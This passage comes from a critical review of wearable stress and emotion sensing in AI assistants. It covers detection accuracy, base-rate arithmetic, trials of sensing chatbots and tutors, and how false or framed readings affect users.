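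"Stress" also meant something different in each dataset. Raters had scored the drivers and the speakers from 0 to 1. Calza-Metre and Borzì counted drivers as stressed at 0.75 or above but speakers at 0.20 or above, because a higher cut-off would have left too few stressed speakers to study. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company selling an assistant would have to make a similar choice, and users would probably never see the cut-off.

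The broadest comparison, *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), gives more encouraging transfer results. It tested 16 model designs on 19 public datasets of pulse and sweat recordings. Models trained on real-life data reached an F1 of up to 0.79 on laboratory data, and models trained in semi-realistic settings, such as online job interviews, reached 0.88 on real-life data. But models trained on some real-life datasets and tested on another reached at most 0.49.

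Oddly, the models do worse on the kind of data they trained on. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how much real-life recordings vary. The scoring may also contribute, because F1 depends on how common each label is. If 60% of periods are labelled "stressed", a program that always answers "stressed" gets an F1 of 0.75 without using a sensor. The headline transfer scores also come from the best of several models, whereas a company has to choose its model before customers start using the product.

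Most of the FEEL results use binary labels for arousal (high or low) or valence (positive or negative). A system can classify arousal correctly and still confuse fury with delight, and "negative" valence covers both boredom and terror. Singh and colleagues also tested four classes that combine the two scales. The best F1 ranged from 0.27 in a daily diary study of people with alcohol use disorders to 0.99 on WESAD. Even these four classes group anger with fear, although an assistant should probably respond to the two differently.

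Scores also depended on the source of the labels. Models trained on the emotion a task was meant to cause scored up to 0.87 against expert observers' labels, but no more than 0.63 against people's own reports. The comparison is fragile because the expert labels all came from one set of job interviews, but it suggests that a model can match observers' judgments of a feeling more easily than the person's own report of it.

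### Learning what is normal for one user

A resting pulse of 75 is ordinary for one person and high for another, so calibrating to the individual should help, and it often does. *AdaptStress* (2026) describes an earlier study that followed 69 people for 30 days and found that personalised models had 13% to 22% lower error than generic ones. In another study, which used only a phone's movement sensor, accuracy was 71% with a person's own data and 60% with data from similar people. *Before You Scroll Again* also found that personalisation helped, but it had only 21 participants, one of whom supplied about 17% of the sessions.

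Some calibration methods don't require the user to answer questions. Chai and colleagues rescaled each person's sweat signal using that person's own average and spread. This raised a newly trained model's F1 from 0.50 to 0.68 on WESAD, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.49 on a second dataset of 26 people.

The rescaling behind the WESAD figure used each person's complete recording, including data from after the moment the model was classifying. A live assistant doesn't have that later data and would need a calibration period instead, like the month the Pixel Watch 4 takes to learn a wearer's normal range. Chai and colleagues read the methods of 50 published WESAD studies and found only five that specified whose data set the scale. For the other 45, readers can't tell whether the accuracy applies to the first day of use or only after calibration.

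### Age, gender, skin tone and culture

Researchers know little about whose readings are least accurate, because they have mostly tested young people. The students in the Dutch study were 22.5 years old on average, about four in five were women, and more than 90% were European. WESAD's 15 participants included only three women. Siepe and colleagues found that neither age nor gender made a meaningful difference to how well the stress score matched self-report, but the overall association was so close to zero that it could hardly have been much weaker for any group.

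Singh and colleagues tested whether models trained on one group work on another. For arousal, F1 was about 0.50 to 0.56 both within and across genders. For valence, it was higher across genders (0.69 to 0.71) than within them (0.47 to 0.55), and the pattern for age was similar. They conclude that bodily signs of valence carry over well between groups. But a model would normally do best on the group it trained on, so the result may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Their older group also started at 25, so the study doesn't show how well the models would work for a 70-year-old whose heart responds less to stress or who takes medication that slows it.

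Skin tone could affect accuracy because watches measure the pulse with light, and melanin absorbs some of it. Watches can therefore get a weaker signal from darker skin, although manufacturers can partly compensate with brighter light or other wavelengths. Neither Siepe and colleagues nor Amin and colleagues broke down their results by skin tone, so their averages could hide a difference.

Culture affects both the signals and the answers people give about how they feel, which researchers use to score the readings. People from different cultures may differ in what they call stress and in how willing they are to admit to it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't account for culture or health. Of the 34 studies that Sharma and colleagues reviewed, only one aimed mainly to reduce bias, and its accuracy was between 43% and 54%. A company that wants to sell a sensing assistant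 worldwide would have to do most of the testing across cultures itself.

### Do words and tone of voice work better?

Words have an advantage over a pulse because they often include the cause of a feeling. A language model can infer from "They put their own name on my report" that the user's news is bad, which it couldn't infer from a heart rate. Tone can help where the words are ambiguous.

In daily life, however, audio has not clearly outperformed body signals at detecting stress. Four of the studies in Sharma and colleagues' review recorded audio, all from the same group of clinical staff. One classified stress as high or low with an F1 of 0.64, and the best result in another was a correlation of 0.08. Four studies that classified stress in the same staff without audio had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.72. The audio systems were older than today's voice models and were used in busy workplaces,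 so a current model may well do better in a one-to-one conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also include a study that used a large language model to estimate stress, much as a chatbot connected to a health app might. The study used data from 16 people, and the estimates had an average error of 0.32. The researchers reported no comparison with a simpler method, so it is hard to say whether the language model was more accurate than one.

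Accuracy scores for text and voice models are hard to compare fairly with those for watches, because developers often test the models against observers' judgements, whereas Siepe and colleagues compared the watch's readings with wearers' own reports.

To compare these sources properly, researchers would have to ask users how they feel as they write, then score the words, the voice and the watch against the same answers. None of the studies described here did this for conversations with a chatbot. For now, the Dutch results suggest that a watch's stress score would add very little to what an assistant could learn from an angry email, while its record of a short night's sleep might add something the email leaves out.

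### How many alerts would be right?

Even if a detector did well in every test, most of its alerts could be false, because people are calm more often than they are stressed or in crisis. The share of false alerts also depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of stressful periods it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of calm periods in which it raises no alert.

Suppose a detector correctly identifies 85% of stressful periods and 85% of calm ones, and a user is stressed in 5 of every 100 periods. Over those 100 periods, it would give an average of 4.25 correct alerts (85% of 5) and 14.25 false ones (15% of 95). About 23% of the alerts would be correct (4.25 ÷ 18.5), a share called the positive predictive value.

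The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common stress is. If the user were stressed in 30 of every 100 periods, 71% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Laboratory figures mislead partly because experimenters arrange for stress to fill a large part of the session. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common stress is. One three-day study of university students in Sharma and colleagues' review did report the share of correct alerts. Its detector caught 91% of stressful periods, and 57% of its alerts were correct.

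Context can make a larger share of alerts correct. If the detector ran only on evenings when a user drafted an angry email after 11 p.m., and half of those evenings were stressful, 85% of its alerts would be correct at the same 85% sensitivity and specificity. This is because the draft and the late hour would already have raised the probability of stress from 5% to 50%. However, 85% is a generous assumption for a consumer watch, given how weakly the Garmin score tracked what students felt.

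Rare emergencies are much harder to detect accurately. If 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis, then 100 of every 100,000 users are. A system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90 of them and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,900 users, or 999 people, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the system could wrongly flag no more than 90 people, which would require a specificity of about 99.91%.

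## Does adapting to a sensed state leave people better off?

A detector that is often wrong could still help if its mistakes are minor. A needless suggestion to breathe slowly wastes a minute, although a dozen a day would be annoying. Whether sensing is worthwhile therefore depends on whether people end up less stressed, or learn more, than they would with the same assistant and no sensor, as well as on accuracy.

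One argument for sensing is that people seldom ask for help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui et al., 2026) cites research on online surveys in which often fewer than 10% of respondents opened the optional explanations. Many had already misread the question by the time help arrived. People may also fail to mention strain because they haven't noticed it. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh et al., 2026) points out that a chatbot can't account for its user having slept only four hours unless the user notices and mentions it. One participant in that study said that wearing a ring had helped them realise they could be stressed without noticing.

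The benefit also depends on timing. Advice to leave an angry email until morning helps only if it comes before the user sends it. *Under Pressure* (2025), a study of office workers, emphasizes the importance of timing but also finds that stress can have positive effects, so a sign of stress is not always a reason to step in. Someone working well against a deadline, for example, may not want an assistant to calm them down.

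A just-in-time adaptive intervention is support whose timing and content depend on the person's current measured state. It is usually a "push" intervention, which the system offers unprompted, rather than a "pull" intervention, which the person requests. Sensing can help a system decide when to offer support, as when a watch suggests a break at 11:40 p.m. It can also help the system decide what to say in a conversation the user started, which is closer to what chatbots connected to health apps do now. A system could do one of these well and the other poorly.

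### Deciding when to help

*Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) reports a four-week study in which 86 people were given stress-reduction exercises. Some participants scheduled the exercises themselves, while the system prompted others when it judged that they were stressed. The prompted participants completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more than the other group's, either right after an exercise or over the whole study.

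Even the higher completion rate may not be due to sensing. Participants said the prompts made them feel accountable, and prompts at arbitrary times might have had the same effect, but Howe and colleagues had no group that received them. Participants also wanted some control over the timing.

*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) compared sensor-timed prompts with random ones. Participants wore a heart monitor, and a 12-hour calibration period showed how each person's heart rate variability (HRV) normally varied with movement. Over the next three days, the software sent a prompt when HRV had been well below the expected level for 13 of the previous 28 minutes, and sent other prompts at random times. After each prompt, participants rated their stress, did a one-minute exercise and rated their stress again.

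In the first trial, 60 people breathed slowly, at six breaths a minute. In the second, 50 people focused either on their own breathing or on a nonliving object, and the software chose between the two at random. Reported stress fell slightly after the exercises, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.07 in the second. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues had expected a larger fall after sensor-timed prompts, but neither the kind of prompt nor the choice of exercise in the second trial made a significant difference. The fall in stress may have come just from stopping for a minute.

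Heart rate variability (HRV) rose more when a breathing exercise followed a sensor-timed prompt, and it was still higher over the next ten minutes. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues suggest that this could benefit the heart. However, the sensor sent prompts only when HRV was unusually low, and an unusually low measurement tends to return towards normal on its own. To find out how much of the rise was natural recovery, the researchers would have had to send no prompt during some of the dips.

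The first trial also had few sensor-timed prompts to analyse. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2024) reported in *Triggered by the Heart*, an earlier version of the paper, that only 32% of participants received any. The average was about four per person, out of 45 prompts in total. Only about 20 people contributed to the comparison, so the trial could have missed a modest effect on how stressed people felt.

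A prompt can also be unwelcome at a stressful moment. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers, both PhD students with high self-reported stress, wore smartwatches for 22 days and logged 98 events that the watches had flagged. They rated 43 as negative, 30 as neutral and 25 as positive, and wanted a chatbot's help with only 22 of the 98. "Rushing to catch a flight" and "Feeling hungry" were negative but needed no intervention, and trouble with code only sometimes needed one.

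Of the 43 negative events, the students wanted help with 20. An assistant that perfectly distinguished unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and offered help with each unpleasant one, would therefore have offered unwanted help more than half the time. Two students are too few to establish a general rate, but the result shows that recognising stress is different from recognising when someone wants help with it.

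The two students also used their chatbots at different times. One usually consulted the chatbot soon after an event and wanted help with 16 of 48 events. The other mostly waited until the end of the day and wanted help with 6 of 50. Neupane and colleagues think this suggests that people are more likely to use help in the moment. Many of the problems may also have resolved themselves by evening, in which case an immediate prompt would have offered help the student didn't need.

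The student who sought immediate help found generic advice such as "take a deep breath" frustrating and preferred suggestions about the specific problem, such as a structured way to debug code. The chatbot could make these suggestions because the student had typed a short description of the situation; the watch contributed only the timing. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), some experts who tried a prototype called EmBot similarly encouraged structured follow-up questions instead of long, generic responses. Several also recommended that the chatbot explain why it had detected stress.

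*EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes an earbud-based prototype that automatically starts and stops guided meditations. It starts one when the wearer's heart rate is at least 10% above baseline and heart rate variability is at least 10% below, unless the wearer has recently been moving around. A language model writes the meditation, and the earbuds play it in segments of about 280 words. After each segment, the software checks the wearer's heart rate and stops the meditation if the rate has returned to baseline.

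Hummel and colleagues present EarStreAM as a demonstration and report no data on whether it helps. It ends a meditation when the user's heart rate slows, on the assumption that this indicates relief. But a few minutes of sitting still might slow someone's heart rate enough to end the meditation even if they are just as worried as before.

### Deciding what to say

Chatbots without sensors can help people. Shimgekar and colleagues cite reviews of randomised trials that found modest to moderate benefits from mental health chatbots. If people feel better after using a sensing chatbot, the conversation itself may be the reason.

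Shimgekar and colleagues therefore compared their own sensing chatbot, MEM-STRESS, with a similar one that received no sensor data. MEM-STRESS uses data from an Oura ring as a memory of how the user's body has been doing. The memory has three layers:

- The first is an archive of about 160 measurements a day, including sleep, heart rate and activity. The chatbot never reads it directly.
- In the second, software compares the previous day with the user's own average so far and writes out each change in plain language. It labels changes of less than 5% as stable.
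- For the third, a language model combines those changes with a summary of past conversations and writes a cautious description of how the user may be doing.

The chatbot uses the second and third layers to open the conversation and to choose from a list of 48 coping skills. The skills come from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches practical ways to handle distress. If the user's account conflicts with the data, the chatbot is instructed to prioritise the user's account.

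In the study, 60 adults from a university community each had a conversation every other day for four weeks. Half used MEM-STRESS, and the other half used a chatbot that had the same language model and list of skills but remembered only conversations. Participants filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, before the study and after their 4th, 8th and 12th sessions.

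| Average stress score | Ring data and conversations | Conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| After 4 sessions | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| After 8 sessions | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| After 12 sessions | 20.5 | 21.6 |

In a study by Shimgekar and colleagues, stress fell by 14.2% in the group with ring data and by 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They estimate that over 12 sessions, stress scores fell 2.3 points more with ring data (95% confidence interval: 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less), so the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none. With 30 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only a fairly large effect.

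Most of the gap between the groups appeared at the last reading. After eight sessions, stress had fallen by 2.6 points in the ring group and 1.9 points in the conversation-only group. It then rose by about a point in the conversation-only group and fell slightly further in the ring group. One more reading could have made the result look considerably stronger or weaker.

The researchers also didn't assign people to groups at random. Each person's group depended on which of two flyers they answered, whether a ring was available, and quotas. One flyer invited people to try a smart ring, which may have attracted people who expected it to help. The ring group also started out more stressed, and people who join a study during an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway (regression to the mean). Shimgekar and colleagues think this may explain part of the decline, which was clearest among women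 and people with master's degrees. In both subgroups, ring users had started out significantly more stressed than the comparison group.

The ring data changed the conversations. The chatbot with this data mentioned activity in 71.8% of sessions and sleep in 68.0%. It suggested TIPP, a set of calming techniques that includes cold water and paced breathing, in 14.5% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for the other chatbot. In the final questionnaire, 44.4% of the ring group praised how well the responses were tailored to them, compared with 14.3% of the other group.

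Yet the groups rated the recommendations about equally, and most people in both found the suggestions generic or repetitive. Part of the difference in personalisation may also have come from the opening message. MEM-STRESS wrote a new one for each session, while the other chatbot used a fixed template that repeated what the user had just written. A fresh opening based on the user's own words might have seemed just as personal.

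Mood improved during conversations with both chatbots, with no significant difference between the two. The average improvement was slightly larger in the group without the ring data, perhaps because that group started its conversations in a worse mood. The most likely cause of the improvement is something both groups received, such as the guided reflection or the coping skills.

Sensing also had drawbacks. Nearly half of the ring group (48.1%) reported sensor or tracking problems, and one participant said the chatbot had told them they slept badly when they had slept well. The ring group also wrote less than the other group. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the memory may have replaced some of the participants' own reflection, which would matter if writing about a problem is part of what helps.

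UbiMyTherapist, a prototype from the University of Ottawa, builds a profile of the user by combining emotional cues in heart signals, speech or text with medical history and a database of clinical psychology. In the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, lead researcher Karim Alghoul says the results "confirmed that integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference".

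The evaluation in *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, a thesis, doesn't show that adapting to a person's emotions leaves them better off. In it, 24 participants compared four versions: plain GPT-4o, GPT-4o with better instructions, GPT-4o with access to reference material, and the full system. The thesis attributes the higher ratings for empathy and personalisation to a combination of reference material, user context and emotional history, but doesn't isolate the contribution of emotion. Participants also rated the quality of the conversation, not whether they felt better the following week. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, reports that the study tested only the mode in which the user starts the conversation. Live help triggered by a smartwatch is still a plan.

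### Help with learning and tasks

Learning is easier to study than stress because a test can show whether the help worked. Researchers were building tutors that respond to students' states long before language models were common. In 2010, Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser published a way to detect students' feelings from conversation, body language and facial features. Two years later, D'Mello and three colleagues described Gaze Tutor, which reacted to students' eye movements. A tutor based on a language model can also rewrite the lesson while teaching it.

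Shukla, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) built *GuideAI*, a tutor of this kind that uses an eye tracker, a heart-rate band and a posture camera. If the signals suggest that a learner is overloaded, the tutor breaks the material into smaller pieces. If they suggest stress, it may offer reassurance or a breathing exercise. Each of the 25 participants studied one topic with GuideAI and another with an ordinary language-model tutor, at least a day apart. The same sensors monitored them both times, so the novelty of being monitored can't easily explain the results.

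| Material | Problem-solving score, ordinary tutor | Problem-solving score, GuideAI | Recall score, ordinary tutor | Recall score, GuideAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% | 75% | 64% | 65% |
| Images | 48% | 78% | 62% | 82% |
| Audio | 59% | 70% | 52% | 70% |
| Video | 68% | 72% | 70% | 72% |

These are large gains for text, images and audio, at least on tests taken immediately afterwards. Participants also found GuideAI less mentally demanding and less frustrating. But GuideAI also had the advantage of access to the learner's handwritten notes. It captured an image of them every minute, checked them with a language model and corrected misunderstandings. Such corrections should improve test scores without any information about the learner's pupils or pulse.

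GuideAI restructured or simplified the material about five times a session, and prompted learners about breathing or posture only about once. Clearer explanations might have helped regardless of when they came. To tell whether the sensing helped, Shukla and colleagues would have needed to compare GuideAI with a version that simplified the lesson equally often but ignored the sensors.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing timing alone. They asked 32 people general-knowledge questions while recording their mouse movements and measuring their EDA with electrodes on two fingers. When the signals suggested that someone was struggling, a pop-up offered an explanation from a language model. The system then adjusted how readily it would offer help on the next question, for example more readily after an unaided wrong answer and less readily when someone declined help and answered correctly.

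Each participant used three versions in random order, one that followed these rules, one that reversed them and one that made random adjustments. Participants answered 62% of questions correctly with the proper rules, 55% with random adjustments and 51% with reversed rules. The 7-point lead over random adjustments is a fairer estimate of the benefit of timing than the 21% improvement that Liu and colleagues describe. Their figure is the difference between 62% and the 41% that participants scored in a calibration round at the start, and even the reversed rules beat that round by 10 percentage points.

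Some of that lead may come from people getting more help. Over 20 questions, they accepted an average of 9.8 explanations with the proper rules and 6.8 with random adjustments. All three versions used the same sensors, so the experiment tested the rules for adjusting the system, not the value of the signals. The rules relied on whether people had answered correctly, and the system knew in advance which questions were hard. An assistant could offer help on hard questions, or after a wrong answer, without sensors.

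### A trial with real, sham and no signals

To isolate the effect of sensing, researchers could run a placebo-controlled trial. Everyone would wear the same type of ring and use the same chatbot for the same number of sessions. A computer would randomly assign each person to one of three groups. In the first, the chatbot would receive the person's real signals. In the second, it would receive sham signals, such as believable readings from another day. In the third, it would receive no signals and no instructions to act on them. As far as possible, neither the participants nor the people analysing the results would know whose signals were real.

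| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real signals do better than sham signals or none | The sensing helped |
| Real and sham signals do equally well, and better than none | The extra attention helped, or the feeling of being understood |
| All three groups improve equally | The chatbot helped, or people improved with time |
| Sham signals do worse than none | Wrong readings cause harm |

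A fourth group without a chatbot could show how much people improve with time alone. MEM-STRESS compared real signals only with no signals, and the group without signals also had no ring, so the result fits either of the first two explanations.

Sham signals are easiest to use when testing timing. The software could copy the prompt times from another participant, so that both groups receive the same number of prompts at similar hours. Matching the number would avoid the problem in the study by Liu and colleagues, where better timing also meant more help. The same person could also alternate between real and sham timing from day to day, if the sensor triggers often enough for a fair comparison.

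Conversations are harder to fake, because someone who slept for eight hours will notice if the chatbot sympathizes with them for sleeping only four. Researchers could restrict the sham to signals that people can't easily check, such as overnight HRV, or let the signals influence the advice without mentioning them. Either choice would make the chatbot less like a real product. At the end, researchers should ask participants to guess which group they were in, to check whether the sham worked. They would also need participants' consent in advance to give them false information about their bodies, and should exclude any reading that might lead someone to seek or delay medical care.

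Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have the standard 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a trial needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference divided by the spread of scores. The 2.3-point advantage in MEM-STRESS is about half the starting spread of 4.7 points, so detecting it would take about 64 people per group. The difference between real and sham signals would probably be smaller, because both groups would receive the extra attention. If *d* were 0.2, each group would need about 400 people.

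Researchers should also measure stress at times well apart from the conversations. In MEM-STRESS, participants answered the later questionnaires right after a chat, which may have lowered the scores in both groups. A follow-up some months later would show whether any benefit lasted, and counting unwanted prompts would help measure the burden on users.

Another useful group to add would have a chatbot that receives no signals but begins by asking how the person slept and how they feel. If those questions worked as well as the ring, the assistant wouldn't need it.

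## What happens when an assistant tells people how they feel?

Telling people they are stressed can make them more stressed. Suppose the late-night email writer is mildly annoyed and wide awake after two coffees. If the watch displays "high stress", the writer may mistake alertness for anxiety or start to worry about their heart. Worry speeds up the pulse, so the next reading seems to confirm the last one. Similarly, someone told at breakfast that they slept badly may notice every yawn, skip the gym and blame an ordinary afternoon slump on the night before.

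A correct reading could have the same effects. Researchers often study false readings because they can assign them at random, which separates the effect of the message from the effect of the person's real state.

### Experiments with false and framed readings

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measured their electrodermal activity. The system presented the signal to one group as a sign of being "alert and engaged" and to another as a sign of being "stressed". A third group saw it without a label. The labels significantly influenced the emotions people reported. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had information about their emotions that they lacked.

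Neither label was plainly false, since EDA can't distinguish engagement from stress. The designers chose which word to use. Some participants may have given the answer the screen seemed to call for without feeling any different. But people outside the laboratory may be just as ready to defer. In a survey of 188 people, Hollis and colleagues found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking, and many respondents expected it to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

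A false reading can also calm people. Costa and colleagues (2016) built EmotionCheck, a wrist device that vibrates like a heartbeat, and tested it on 67 students who faced a presentation. According to the review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, only one condition used the wearer's real heart rate. Students who felt a false, slow heartbeat stayed less anxious than those in the control group and the other conditions. But the experiment covered one short task, and the effect might fade once wearers discover the heartbeat isn't theirs.

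Experiments on sleep feedback have had conflicting results. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), 63 people with insomnia wore a watch that displayed an invented assessment of their sleep when they got up. By evening, those told they had slept badly felt less alert (*d* = 0.79) and more sleepy or fatigued (*d* = 0.55) than those told they had slept well. The groups hardly differed on a test of vigilance (*d* = 0.12), so the feedback changed how well people thought they were functioning more than how well they performed. Every participant received feedback, so the differences between the groups may be due as much to the good news helping as to the bad news hurting.

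*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) found no such effect in people who considered themselves healthy sleepers. Participants kept a sleep diary for a week and then received a made-up sleep score of either 92 or 22 out of 100. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score made no significant difference to anxiety, alertness at bedtime or reported sleep over the following week. But they saw it only once, by email, whereas a watch can deliver a score every morning. Their average of 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire also falls in the range that usually indicates poor sleep, even though they considered themselves healthy sleepers.

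Some clinicians worry about orthosomnia, an anxious preoccupation with getting perfect sleep according to a tracker. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* estimated that 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% of 523 people had it, depending on how much worry about sleep counted as a case. Only people who owned a tracker could count as cases, so these figures can't show whether trackers cause the worry or worried people buy trackers.

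In the longest of these experiments with false readings, *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. After a week without a step count, some people saw an accurate count and others saw one that was 40% too low or 40% too high. Compared with the accurate group, those with the low count reported worse mood, self-esteem and mental health, and their blood pressure and heart rate rose, although they walked no less. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain higher blood pressure. However, Zahrt and colleagues examined many outcomes without correcting for chance findings, and they describe the results as preliminary.

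The inflated count had little effect, so false bad news seems to have hurt more than false good news helped. A fourth group saw accurate counts and learned how beliefs about exercise can affect health. Their mood improved compared with that of people who saw only the counts, which suggests that teaching users how to interpret a number can change its effect.

Telling people the general goal of a tracker is a milder influence than telling them how they feel now, and it may not affect their well-being. Hollis (2018), in *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, varied the stated goal of a stress tracker used during an exam and of a mood-tracking app used over 21 days. Some participants were told that the aim was to reduce stress or feel more positive, and others that it was to know themselves better. Well-being didn't differ significantly between the groups in either study.

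Smartwatch users interviewed for *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) reacted differently when the watch's data didn't match how they felt. Some who felt stressed calmed down when the watch showed them in a better state. One was satisfied with a night's sleep until a low score left them "a bit demotivated for the day". Four felt worse when the watch showed a good result after a bad night, mostly because the result didn't reflect what they had been through. Others ignored the mismatch. Their reactions depended on how much they trusted the device and themselves.

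### From numbers to sentences

Most of these experiments used a score, a label or a vibration. A language model can turn the same data into an explanation, which many users would welcome. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (2026) calls the effort of translating graphs into everyday meaning an "interpretive burden" that such agents could relieve.

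Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, focus on the step where a signal becomes language, which they call the translation boundary. A system may infer only a 60% chance of stress, but the sentence "you are stressed" drops that uncertainty and keeps the authority of the sensor. Lee and Calvo call this an "illusion of objectivity" because people treat typed words as subjective and data from the body as fact. People may therefore believe a claim from a watch that they would question if a chatbot had based it on their typing.

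Language models also tend to add causes that the data don't support. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, had three models write 14,922 explanations of days on which a US college student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's recent average. Another model checked each explanation for 16 kinds of overreach, such as naming an unsupported cause. When the prompt only asked what might have caused the unusual day, the explanations contained on average a little over two kinds of overreach. The models usually described the change correctly, then attributed it to something like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

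Overreach fell by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset, when a stricter prompt required the models to stay within the evidence, admit gaps and separate observation from inference. Giving the models more data helped less reliably. In one dataset, adding phone use, conversations, classes and deadlines made almost no difference, perhaps because a deadline makes a story about stress more plausible without showing that the student was stressed. Hedging didn't solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" still goes too far if nothing in the data indicates stress.

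The original prompt invited guesses, and all three models were small, so the best current models may do better. But an assistant that explains why a user had a bad day is answering much the same question, and users often have no record to check its answer against.

### Answers on request and unprompted alerts

Lee and Calvo argue that giving users a reading of their state is riskier when the system sends it unprompted ("push") than when the user asks for it ("pull"). Someone who asks over breakfast why they feel tired has chosen the moment and is probably ready to think about the answer. An unprompted alert may arrive when they are in a meeting, with other people or already anxious. Because it interrupts them, it also implies that something is wrong. Lee and Calvo therefore suggest that assistants should normally wait for a question or give occasional summaries, and keep real-time alerts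 for higher-risk situations.

Lee and Calvo also propose that an assistant should switch to gentler language when it detects possible anxiety, hiding the numbers and asking about recent exercise instead of announcing stress. This safeguard relies on the same uncertain inference as the alert, so a user whose anxiety goes undetected would get the blunter message. Using gentle wording for every unprompted alert would avoid this problem. Their paper is a design argument and doesn't test either approach.

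The interviews in *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* dealt mainly with alerts that the system initiates. Fifteen mental health experts, including clinicians and researchers, tried or watched EmBot, a phone app that responds to signs of stress from a wearable. The study used simulated stress events so that the experts could concentrate on the design. EmBot sends a notification, lets the user confirm, reject or explain the detection, and only then begins a conversation.

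The experts advised that assistants explain a detection and name the signal behind it. One suggested "I picked up a bit of stress, maybe your heart rate went up", and another wanted users to be able to ask whether the cause was heart rate or movement. With that information, someone who has just run for a bus can dismiss the alert. The experts also recommended capping the number of alerts and noticing when users had stopped engaging.

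They warned that users might give a message more authority because a wearable had triggered it, and might treat it as clinical guidance. Naming the signal could make this worse, since a precise heart rate sounds more convincing than a vague remark. Lee and Calvo have a similar concern about phrases such as "the sensor says", and propose presenting the evidence with its limits. A message that mentions a fast pulse, for example, should also mention that coffee can cause one.

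EmBot's confirmation step protects users from obvious mistakes, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy. Users have already read that they may be stressed, and the study by Hollis and colleagues suggests that this can influence their answers. A system that learns from these confirmations could assign steadily higher confidence to its own suggestions. To learn what users felt before they saw its estimate, it would have to ask them first, at least some of the time.

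### Whom to believe when the watch and the user disagree

When a watch displays "stressed" and the user feels fine, the watch may be right, because people have limited insight into their bodily signals, according to research cited by Shimgekar and colleagues. A participant in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), a study of wearables for low- and middle-income countries, was shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate and concluded, "My judgment is quite wrong."

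People who find it especially hard to notice their own anxiety may benefit most. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot randomised trial, tested alerts from a device called the Anxiety Meter on autistic children. During stressful laboratory tasks, children who used it were more likely than the comparison group to start calming strategies, and their heart rates rose less. The alerts helped by prompting the children to do something, such as breathe deeply, as well as by telling them they were anxious.

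The opposing case is that a person's own interpretation partly determines what they feel. If Barrett's constructionist view is right, interpreting a state as excitement helps make it excitement, so a user who says "I'm excited" is doing more than reporting something the watch could have measured better. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) calls a person's authority over what their emotions mean "affective sovereignty" and bases it on the limits of measurement.

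Both cases can be right because they concern different claims. A watch measures heart rate more accurately than its wearer can, but the wearer knows better whether the experience is pleasant. Neither the watch's reading nor the wearer's own account can establish the cause for certain. Bodily strain and felt stress correspond only weakly, so signs of strain are weak evidence that someone who feels fine is mistaken. It may still be worth telling them about the strain.

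Users can also be wrong about their own feelings. Someone can be angry and sincerely deny it, for example. An assistant can therefore ask how they feel, but it shouldn't correct their answer, especially since stress detectors are often wrong. If the user says they are fine, the assistant should accept this as the answer about their feelings and stop mentioning stress.

An assistant can defer to the user about stress and still recommend medical advice about a possible heart problem. In *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (2026), a study of people with cardiovascular disease, an 82-year-old man said he relied on his own feelings to confirm his watch's normal reading for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. This condition can occur without symptoms, so feeling well is not a good reason to dismiss a warning.

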